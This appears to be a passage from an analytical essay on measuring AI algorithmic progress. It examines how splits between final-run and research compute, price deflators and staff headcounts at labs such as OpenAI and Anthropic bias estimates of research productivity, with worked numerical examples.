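Ho responded to both criticisms in his February 2026 post for Epoch AI. He called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He also accepted that much of what looked like a steady stream of new inventions probably came from scaling up a few, and concluded that almost all existing estimates were misleading.

He still doubts that scale explains everything. He objects to extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most 10^18, and under 10^17 for LSTMs. The total of 6,930x also equals only 2.23x a year, well below his best guess of 10x, though he notes that the two numbers measure somewhat different things. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and scale-dependent algorithms can't explain that improvement.

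If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs don't look that different. Ho thinks better data explains much of this gap. Training on a larger model's output may explain another part. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the language model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute, which counts as an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. But Ho isn't sure such training explains enough of the gap, since some studies that tried to exclude these models still found very fast progress.

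His most direct evidence for fast progress compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after about the same amount of training compute, so scale can't account for the difference. He estimates the improvement at 2x to 5x a year, based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's GPT models. But gpt-oss-20b also benefited from whatever OpenAI had learned about choosing data for such tests, so the result measures algorithms and data together.

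### Experiments that hold algorithms fixed

Whitfill proposes that experimenters assign compute or algorithms at random. When the experimenter sets the compute, it can't depend on how good the algorithms are, so selection disappears. The experimenter also counts the operations, so the compute records contain almost no error. To measure progress between 2023 and 2025, a laboratory could train models with each year's algorithms at several sizes and compare the compute needed to reach the same loss. Training at several sizes would also show whether the gain from newer algorithms grows with scale.

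Such experiments overstate the advantage of new algorithms if the old ones are tuned less carefully. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older method of adjusting a model during training, was inherently worse than its successor Adam for Transformers, but a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found little published work on scaling LSTMs and notes that better settings might narrow the gap it measured. It includes no experiments on training data, because changing the dataset usually changes the test as well. Prediction loss also isn't the same as capability, and may barely reflect gains from post-training.

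The main obstacle is the amount of compute needed. The team's final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, or 24 chip-days. Suppose another team trained both designs at four sizes, each four times the last, with the largest run using 10^23 FLOP. Tuning the learning rate the same way, with eight short trials that each use 5% of a full run's data, would add 40%. The total would be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 115,000 chip-days on V100s running at 30% of their top speed. Newer chips would finish sooner, but even the largest run would use about 1,500 times less compute than Epoch AI estimates for Claude Opus 4.

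A smaller version with its largest runs at 10^20 FLOP would be affordable and still useful. It would take about 115 chip-days and extend the LSTM curve a thousandfold beyond its current end. If the exponents stayed at 0.067 and 0.093, the case for scale-dependent progress would be much stronger. If the LSTM's exponent moved towards the Transformer's, much of the 352x would turn out to come from the extrapolation.

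## Compute spent on experiments rather than final training runs

AI laboratories constantly run experiments on new designs, which together use far more compute than the final training runs for the models they release. Research compute includes these experiments, synthetic data generation, and the training of models that a company never releases. R&D compute is research compute plus the compute used for final training runs.

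Outside analysts can often estimate training compute from what a company discloses about a model, but there is little public information about research compute. Training compute is a reliable proxy for research compute only while the company divides its compute between the two in the same proportions every year.

### How three companies divided their compute

Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024 from figures that the company showed investors and journalists later reported. OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. It amortised the research figure over "multiple years", spreading each year's cost over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on R&D compute in total. Epoch AI used only the total because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated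 training from research.

It then estimated that the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025 cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the total. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over four years instead of two, R&D compute would have been $7 billion and the share about 7%.

Most of the $480 million comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). The geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. The number of chips contributes most to the uncertainty because it has the widest range, a factor of 2.5.

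Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those totals with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
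| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for a model's development months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. When spending grows fast, the estimated share that went to final training runs depends on the length of this delay. If MiniMax's spending tripled every year, its share would be 17% with no delay and 30% with a delay of two quarters. Z.ai's spending total leaves out hardware that the company owned or leased itself, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

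Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. If the idea is right, the share a company spends on final runs should fall as it catches up with the leaders. Its training compute would then grow more slowly than its research compute in the years when analysts most want to explain its progress.

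### From FLOP to dollars

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu knew the total in dollars but had estimates of the final runs in FLOP, so they converted one into the other:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

The chip is Nvidia's H800, with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.

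Denain and Wu used these ranges for pre-training, with 80% of the probability between the two ends. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a utilisation and a price at random from the ranges, calculating the cost, and repeating this 50,000 times to see how widely the results spread. Utilisation accounts for about 60% of the variance from these two inputs, and price for the rest. Together they produce a 90% interval whose upper end is about four times its lower end.

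Each simulation used one utilisation value and one price for every model, on the assumption that both mostly reflected market conditions. This keeps the interval wide. With separate draws for each model, high and low values would partly cancel, and for a company with nine models of equal size, the upper end of the interval would be only about 1.6 times the lower end.

MiniMax's share is also uncertain because the company disclosed too little about its video model Hailuo 02 to estimate the compute precisely. The 90% interval for the model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million, much wider than uncertainty about utilisation and price alone would produce. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%). Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo from the cost of final runs but couldn't remove the experiments behind it from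 the total.

The treatment of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, is less clear. The main text gives its utilisation as 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The geometric midpoint of the appendix's range is about a third of the main text's, so using it roughly triples the estimated compute for this part of training.

All three shares are shares of spending. Experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips wait between runs. If experiments reach half the utilisation of final runs, a company that spends 10% of its money on final runs uses 18% of its FLOP on them. The gap doesn't affect growth rates as long as the relative utilisation stays the same. If engineers kept chips as busy during experiments as during final runs, research compute would double with no change in spending.

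### A year in which the split changes

Suppose a lab's R&D compute triples in a year, from 100 units to 300, while the share used for final training runs falls from 30% to 10%. Final runs then use 30 units in both years, and research compute rises from 70 units to 270, or 3.9x. Suppose also that test scores imply a threefold rise in effective compute, that research staff doubles, and that salaries are a third of the research budget, as in the running example.

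Training compute didn't grow, so algorithms must have improved 3x, or 1.10 log points. Research effort grew by:

(0.33 × 0.69) + (0.67 × 1.35) = 1.13

With a return to research of 1, effort explains slightly more than all of the algorithmic progress. Research productivity fell by only about 3%.

The table compares this result with what analysts would find if they lacked one of the two series.

| Figures the analyst uses | Algorithmic progress | Growth of research effort | Research productivity |
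|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures for both | 3x | 1.13 | down 3% |
| Training compute for both | 3x | 0.23 | up 138% |
| R&D compute for both | none | 0.96 | down 62% |
| Training compute for final runs, R&D compute for research | 3x | 0.96 | up 14% |

An analyst who uses training compute both to calculate the algorithmic residual and to measure research compute gets the residual right, because training compute is the correct input there. But research compute then appears not to have grown, so the analyst concludes that each unit of research effort produced 2.4 times as much progress as before. An observer could easily mistake this apparent gain for the effect of AI systems doing research, when the laboratory had only run more experiments.

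Using R&D compute for both causes the opposite mistake. The analyst thinks the final run used three times as much compute, attributes the whole improvement in test scores to that compute, and concludes that a year of heavy research contributed nothing to it.

The last row has the smallest error of the three because research compute makes up most of R&D compute, so the two usually grow at similar rates. In this example, using R&D compute understates the growth of research compute by 0.25 log points, while using training compute understates it by 1.35. R&D compute is therefore a much better substitute than training compute when data on research compute is unavailable.

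The error in the second row depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which rose from 2.3 to 9. This growth of 1.35 log points, multiplied by the weight of two thirds, gives an error of 0.90 in research effort. One regression study fixes the ratio at one third, which sets this error to zero by definition. If training's share stayed at 10% the following year, training and research compute would grow equally fast and the false gain would disappear, so research would seem to have sped up and then slowed down.

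### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's compute for final training runs and its compute for experiments moved in opposite directions with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

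Until around September 2024, most laboratories used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training compute much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its round-number illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total cost of reaching a given capability falls from $202 million to $22 million, or by a factor of about nine.

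This counts as algorithmic progress, but it took many experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI stayed with a smaller model partly because post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experimental compute than OpenAI could spare. Competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, put pressure on OpenAI not to delay.

Suppose GPT-5 used half as much training compute as GPT-4.5. An analyst who used training compute as a proxy for research compute would record a fall of 0.69 log points in a year when R&D spending rose by 0.59. With research compute weighted at two thirds, the analyst would underestimate growth in research effort by about 0.86 log points, even before allowing for cheaper chips, and so overstate growth in research productivity by a factor of 2.4.

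The algorithmic residual is also unreliable if the analyst takes training compute from a trend line. The largest training runs have grown about 5x a year, or 56x over two and a half years. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than 3 times its training compute. The largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than 3 times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat its leading competitors.

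If effective compute at the frontier grew 12x a year, dividing by the 5x trend leaves 2.4x for algorithms. Dividing instead by the best models' own compute growth, at most 1.55x a year, leaves at least 7.7x. The 12x comes from the running example, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it. Some of the disagreement between published estimates of algorithmic progress could come from analysts pairing the capability of one set of models with the compute of another.

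Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that began at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and tripling post-training compute would then roughly double the total training budget. If laboratories return to larger final runs, the error changes sign. In the reverse of the worked example, R&D compute triples and the share spent on final runs rises from 10% to 30%, so training compute grows 9x and research compute 2.3x. An analyst who substitutes training compute for research compute then overstates research effort by 0.90 and finds that research productivity fell by 59%.

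It isn't always clear whether compute should count as training or research. A company may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger one's. Counting it as training compute reduces estimated algorithmic progress by the full amount, while counting it as research compute leaves that estimate unchanged and raises measured research effort.

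### When one growth rate stands in for two

Whitfill and colleagues needed a model of how a slowdown in compute would affect the tasks AI systems can complete. They started from an equation with training compute and research compute as separate inputs:

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × [g(T) + r × g(E)]

Here 0.454 is the effect of effective compute on METR's time horizon, and r is the return to research, 0.95 in the estimate Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI. They assumed that g(T) and g(E) both equal the growth of R&D compute. The equation then reduces to a constant times that rate, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimated that AI systems would reach one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

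In an appendix, they give the exact error from this assumption. If s(T) and s(E) are the shares of training and research in R&D compute, the error in the growth of effective compute is:

[s(E) − r × s(T)] × [g(T) − g(E)]

This is zero if either bracket is zero, and they consider both conditions plausible.

The first bracket is zero only if final runs take 1 ÷ (1 + r) of R&D compute, which is 51% when r is 0.95. Epoch AI found shares between 10% and 23%, and OpenAI's share would require an r of about 9. The gap probably exists because a better algorithm improves every later model while a final run produces only one, which gives laboratories good reason to invest more in research than a single year's progress would justify. The first condition is therefore far from met at the best-documented companies, and the result depends on the second condition.

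Training and research compute would therefore have to grow at the same rate, and GPT-5 is evidence that they don't always. In the worked example, the simplified equation gives 1.95 × 1.10 = 2.14 log points of growth in effective compute, which predicts that the time horizon grows 2.6x in the year. The full equation gives 0 + (0.95 × 1.35) = 1.28 log points, which predicts 1.8x.

This problem affects the forecast of a slowdown more than the account of past progress. If a laboratory's total compute stops growing, the simplified equation implies that its time horizon stops growing too. But the laboratory could raise the share of compute it uses for final training runs from 10% to 20%. Training compute would double and research compute would fall by 11%, so effective compute would grow by 0.69 − 0.11 = 0.58 log points and the time horizon by about 30%. A laboratory can do this only a few times,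 so it would delay a slowdown but not prevent it. Epoch AI makes the related point that laboratories recently kept adding chips while their training runs grew slowly, which left them room to scale up training quickly.

The assumption of a constant split between training and research also supports Whitfill and colleagues' argument that compute has a constant effect on the time horizon. They infer this from the steady growth of both the time horizon and R&D compute. If the split had drifted, both could have grown steadily while the effect of compute rose or fell. Their experiments with the Llama and Qwen families offer separate support, although the fit levels off somewhat at the top. A version of their model that allows for this leveling off requires a specific split, and they use one tenth for training, from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. That version delays one-week tasks by seven years,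 compared with two years in the main version.

Whitfill and colleagues defend using R&D compute by arguing that estimating training compute and then inferring research compute from it would be less accurate. The worked example supports using R&D compute to measure research compute, but not to measure the compute used in final runs.

### What the 2026 listing documents add

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026, before a planned stock market listing. The table uses figures from the filing and estimates based on them, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

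| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8x |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9x |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the highest plausible cost of free access. It includes the compute Anthropic uses to run Claude for its own staff.

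Total compute spending understates the growth of Anthropic's R&D compute by 0.25 log points and overstates the growth of OpenAI's by 0.29. OpenAI's compute spending rose 2.4x in 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, but on the figures above its R&D compute rose only 1.8x, because OpenAI used a growing share of its chips to serve customers. An analyst who compared the two companies using total compute would therefore estimate the gap in R&D compute growth at about 0.5 log points, half or less of the true gap of 1.0.

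The Anthropic figures don't separate final runs from experiments. The company describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If final runs took 30% of the R&D total in 2025 and 10% in 2026, training compute grew 1.6x in dollar terms and research compute 6.4x. If the shares were reversed, training compute grew 15x and research compute 3.8x. The same published totals therefore leave growth uncertain by a factor of 1.7 for research compute and 9 for training compute. Since training compute has a weight of one, the algorithmic residual is also uncertain by a factor of 9. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public track AI development. Publishing the allocation would narrow the range, provided the categories separate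 final runs from everything else.

Another approach is to estimate the compute used to develop individual innovations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Anthropic's spending on R&D compute grew much faster. This is possible because a laboratory can test more ideas each year as well as run larger tests. At a laboratory like Anthropic, growth in compute per innovation would therefore understate growth in research effort.

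### Turning spending into a quantity of compute

Listing documents report spending in dollars, which must be divided by a price to get compute. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) show how far dollars and compute can diverge. They estimated how much electricity AI data centres in the United States use, calculated how many hours each type of chip could run on it, and multiplied those hours by rental prices.

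| Year | Spending on AI compute | Growth | Capacity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | | |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 145% | 212% |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 142% | 214% |

In log points, spending grew by about 0.9 a year and capacity by about 1.14. Using spending growth without correcting for price would understate compute growth by 0.24 in 2024 and 0.26 in 2025. With a weight of two thirds on compute, estimated growth in research effort would be about 0.16 to 0.17 too low, and this error alone would make research productivity seem to rise by about 18% a year.

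The figures imply that the price of a unit of computing power fell by 21% to 23% a year. Korinek and McKelvey held the rental price of each type of chip constant, so the fall comes entirely from the shift to newer chips, which do more work per dollar. The one-year rental price of an H100 also fell, from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s through 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A fall from $3 to $2.25 is another 0.29 log points. If a laboratory rented at current prices and moved to newer chips, its compute could therefore have grown 0.5 log points faster than its spending. A laboratory with multi-year contracts at fixed prices would have gained only from the newer chips, so the right price index differs between laboratories.

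Korinek and McKelvey also assumed, for lack of better data, that companies split compute equally between R&D and serving customers every year. This assumption makes R&D compute grow at the same rate as total compute. In the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, it sometimes grows faster than the total and sometimes slower. As a cross-check, they estimated spending from worldwide chip sales and found that it grew 291% in 2024, twice the American rate, and 166% in 2025. They attribute the difference to geographic coverage.

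They also calculate a second price index, for what customers pay for a given quality of AI output, which falls about 94% a year. Deflating a laboratory's research spending with this index would be a serious mistake, because the price falls partly as a result of better algorithms. Spending that grew 145% would appear as a 39-fold increase in research compute, and algorithmic progress would be counted as an input to itself. Their index of training output has the same problem, since it is raw compute multiplied by Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress.

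Even with the right kind of price, converting spending into compute can substantially change estimated growth rates. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity both from the electrical power the company disclosed and from its cloud spending divided by the price of a chip-hour.

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 384,000 H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 4.5x |
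| Cloud spending and price | 506,000 H100-equivalents | 1.64 million | 3.2x |

The two methods give nearly the same estimate for the end of 2025, and their intervals for the end of 2024 overlap. Their growth rates still differ by 0.33 log points, which is more than the gap between 4x and 5x, the range of common estimates of training compute growth. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the spending method requires guessing how much of each year's spending came late in the year.

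Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute capacity from spending for 2024, because no power figure exists for that year, and from power for 2025. The results, 209,000 and 1.19 million H100-equivalents, imply growth of 5.7x. If the spending method overstated Anthropic's 2024 capacity by as much as it exceeded the power method for OpenAI, the true growth was 7.5x. The 2025 power figure is also uncertain, since it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about Anthropic, a competitor.

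Compute prices don't always fall. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. According to Sacra, a research firm, that quarter included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than usual. Spending was 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, but if the short-term compute cost 50% more per unit than the rest, and the rest cost the same as a year earlier, the quantity of compute grew only 4.0x. An analyst who assumed that prices had kept falling by 20% a year would calculate 6.0x, overstating growth by 0.41 log points.

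Whitfill and colleagues' forecast depends on the same assumption. They converted OpenAI's planned spending into FLOP by assuming that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. If high demand for chips keeps prices up, OpenAI's compute will grow more slowly than they projected, and the delays will be longer than they forecast.

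## Staff counts as a measure of research labour

The other main input to research effort is labour, and outsiders know even less about it than about research compute. AI companies sometimes disclose how many people they employ, but rarely how many of them do research. Analysts therefore use total headcount, which counts a recruiter the same as a research scientist.

### The headcount series

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a yearly series for four laboratories to study whether compute can replace researchers. They used PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies that has a new headcount figure roughly once a year. Epoch AI instead relies on public reports, so that anyone can check the sources. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes what Epoch AI's data contained in September 2025.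 The newest numbers come from Anthropic's stock market filing.

| Source | Coverage | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, used by Whitfill and Wu | DeepMind 2014–2024, OpenAI 2016–2024, Anthropic 2022–2024, DeepSeek 2023–2024 | All staff |
| Epoch AI's company data | Seven companies, 40 staff records in September 2025 | Full-time permanent staff, with separate records for single divisions and contractors |
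| Anthropic's filing | End of 2024 and September 2026 | All employees |

Even an official headcount may not measure what an analyst expects. Epoch AI's figure of 52 for OpenAI in 2016 comes from a tax form, which gives the number of people employed at any time during the calendar year. This can exceed the year-end headcount, so a series that switches from tax forms to year-end counts will slightly understate growth.

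Companies also report staff numbers less often than revenue. To calculate recent revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI assumed that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. If hiring speeds up or stops, the extrapolated figures don't change, and the error ends up in the residual. For example, if staff is growing 3x a year and the extrapolation assumes 2x, it underestimates labour growth by 0.20 log points after half a year.

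Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Its headcount therefore grew 2.7x a year, which is between the 2.4x and 3x in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*.

Revenue figures give a rough staff count for a date in between, September 2025. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $1.4 million per employee for the twelve months to that date. Its other figures imply revenue of about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and growth figures in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) imply about $0.4 billion for the whole of 2024. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2025 was therefore between $2.5 billion and $2.9 billion, which at $1.4 million per employee means roughly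 1,800 to 2,100 employees. Staff grew 2.4x to 2.9x a year before that date and 2.5x to 2.9x a year after it, so hiring shows no clear sign of having sped up or slowed down.

The figures for the other two companies are weaker. The 1.7x and 2x a year already given are for OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues quote a range of 2x to 3x from Whitfill and Wu for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. None of these estimates covers Google DeepMind, which still employed far more people than OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

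### When total headcount gives the right growth rate

Research staff is total staff multiplied by the share of staff who do research. In log points:

g(total staff) = g(research staff) − g(research share)

If research staff are a constant share of total staff, the two grow at the same rate, so using total headcount doesn't bias estimates of growth. Whitfill and Wu assume a constant share because PitchBook doesn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. As with compute, a constant proportional error affects only comparisons of size. For example, many OpenAI employees are in support roles that Google might not count as AI staff, so headcount could overstate OpenAI's research staff relative to Google's.

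If the share of staff who do research falls, headcount overstates the growth of research labour, and estimated research productivity is too low. The share probably fell after 2022, because the laboratories became large businesses. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022. Anthropic's was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Companies growing this fast hire many people to sell and support their products.

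Job advertisements support the same conclusion. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) counted open roles in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

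Suppose that 12% of Anthropic's new staff were researchers, the same share as in its job openings. The research share of all staff could then have stayed constant only if it was already 12%. If it was 40%, a company that grew 2.7x would go from 40 researchers per 100 staff to about 60 per 270, or 22%. Research staff would have grown 1.5x, and headcount would have overstated the growth of research labour by 0.58 log points.

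That is probably too pessimistic. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and laboratories may recruit well-known researchers without advertising. Some engineers outside the research category also do work that research depends on. The comparison covers only one year, so it doesn't show whether the share was the same from 2022 to 2024, the period of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Epoch AI now archives both companies' advertisements daily, so analysts could track the research share of openings over time.

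### A year in which the research share falls

In the earlier example, headcount tripled while research staff doubled. This would happen at a laboratory that grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year while the share of its staff doing research fell from 60% to 40%. With salaries at a third of the research budget, headcount overstates the growth of research effort by 0.14 log points, which hides the whole 14% gain in research productivity.

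Now suppose that in the following year the share stays at 40%, so total staff and research staff both double. Nothing else changes.

| Year | Total staff | Research staff | Research productivity, true | Research productivity, using headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 600 to 1,200 | up 14% | no change |
| 2 | 3,000 to 6,000 | 1,200 to 2,400 | up 14% | up 14% |

Research productivity grew at the same rate in both years, but the analyst sees the improvement begin in year 2. If the laboratory adopted a new coding assistant that year, the analyst would probably credit the assistant, even though the apparent change came from the company finishing building its sales department.

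The size of this error depends on labour's share of the research budget, which is uncertain. In 2022 OpenAI projected costs of $89 million for staff and $416 million for compute and data, according to a report that You and colleagues quote. Staff made up 18% of this total, although the staff figure includes people outside research and the compute figure includes serving users. The error in research effort would be 0.07 log points with an 18% labour share and 0.27 with the 67% share that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI.

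An analyst who takes labour's share of the research budget from company accounts can also make the headcount problem worse. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on all its staff and $2 billion on research compute. Salaries seem to be a third of the research budget, but if only $0.6 billion goes to researchers, their true share is 0.6 ÷ 2.6, or 23%.

### Skill, hours and outside workers

Headcount also gives every researcher the same weight, and Whitfill and Wu's model does too. Suppose a laboratory has 100 senior researchers and 200 junior ones, and the seniors earn three times as much. Over a year the seniors grow to 250 and the juniors to 300. Headcount grows 1.83x, or 0.61 log points. If the analyst instead weights each group by its share of pay at the start of the year, as Jorgenson and Griliches did with schooling, labour grows by:

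(0.6 × 0.92) + (0.4 × 0.41) = 0.71

Headcount understates the growth of labour by 0.11 log points, which raises estimated research productivity by about 4%.

Fast hiring can have the opposite effect. New researchers, however able, need time to learn a laboratory's tools, and they take up the time of colleagues who teach them. If most of a laboratory's researchers are new, headcount may therefore overstate the growth of useful labour. At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months, since only about 940 people could have been there longer.

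Pay data could show which effect is larger. If average pay rises 50% while pay for one fixed grade rises 30%, the mix of staff has improved by about 15%. Whitfill and Wu have both kinds of figure, but mostly for different companies and years. They calculated average pay from financial statements for DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other companies and years, they estimated the pay of one grade of researcher from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. A series that switches from average pay to the pay of one grade can jump even if nobody's pay has changed.

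None of the headcount series records hours. If researchers go from 50 hours a week to 60, headcount misses 0.18 log points of labour growth, and estimated research productivity is about 6% too high. The error lasts only while hours are rising.

Staff counts can also omit outside workers. Epoch AI's main counts leave out part-time data contractors, and companies differ in what they outsource. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for work on human data, such as labelling examples for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated labelling roles, but they note that other laboratories tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. If xAI outsourced these jobs, its headcount would fall while the amount of work stayed the same.

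Suppose contractors who build tests and training environments take 5% of the research budget, and their work grows fivefold in a year when the other inputs grow by 0.96 log points. Leaving them out understates the growth of research effort by:

0.05 × (1.61 − 0.96) = 0.03

Labelling is different because Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a direct input to capability. Leaving out growth in labelling work therefore inflates estimated algorithmic progress, which in turn inflates estimated research productivity.

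Headcount also omits the work of AI agents, which should be counted as research inference compute. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026.

### Mergers and transfers

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and Epoch AI counts the combined division's staff from then on. A merger like this can make labour appear to jump. If a laboratory of 1,000 people absorbs one of 800 and hires nobody, its headcount grows 1.8x. If labour is a third of the research budget, research effort appears to grow by an extra 0.20 log points, and estimated research productivity falls by 18%. The next year, headcount growth returns to normal and research productivity appears to recover. Adding the absorbed laboratory's staff to the earlier years removes the jump, provided the analyst also adds its earlier compute and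 models.

Transfers within a company cause the opposite problem, because research labour changes while headcount doesn't. Suppose 40% of a laboratory's staff do research, and managers move a tenth of all staff from products to research. Research labour rises by a quarter, or 0.22 log points. An analyst who uses headcount misses the increase and overstates the growth of research productivity by about 8%. If managers instead move researchers to a product launch, the analyst understates that growth.

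### Deflating total research spending

Instead of counting people and chips, an analyst can start from what a laboratory spends on research. Spending is price times quantity for each input, so its growth has two parts:

g(research spending) = g(input prices) + g(R)

Subtracting price growth from spending growth gives the growth of research effort. This method doesn't require a count of researchers, and spending already includes contractors' fees and the higher pay of senior staff. The method is hard to apply, though, because there is no suitable price index.

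To see why an ordinary index fails, suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on research compute. As in the running example, its research staff doubles and its research compute triples over the next year. Wages for a given quality of researcher rise 20%, and the price of compute falls 30%. The laboratory then spends $2.4 billion on researchers and $4.2 billion on compute, so its total spending has grown 2.2x, or 0.79 log points.

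| Price index | Growth of prices | Growth of research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and compute prices, weighted one third and two thirds | −0.18 | 0.97 | up 14% |
| Consumer prices, up 3% | +0.03 | 0.76 | up 40% |
| Wages only | +0.18 | 0.61 | up 64% |
| Compute prices only | −0.36 | 1.15 | down 5% |

The first row uses the correct prices and is within 0.01 of the 0.96 found by counting inputs directly. The difference arises because labour's share of spending changed during the year.

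An accurate index requires the same cost shares that make the direct method difficult. These shares matter a great deal because wages and compute prices move in opposite directions. If an analyst gives labour a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.33, the two price changes almost cancel, and estimated research effort grows by 0.78 instead of 0.97. The weights also have to be updated each year to match the laboratory's budget.

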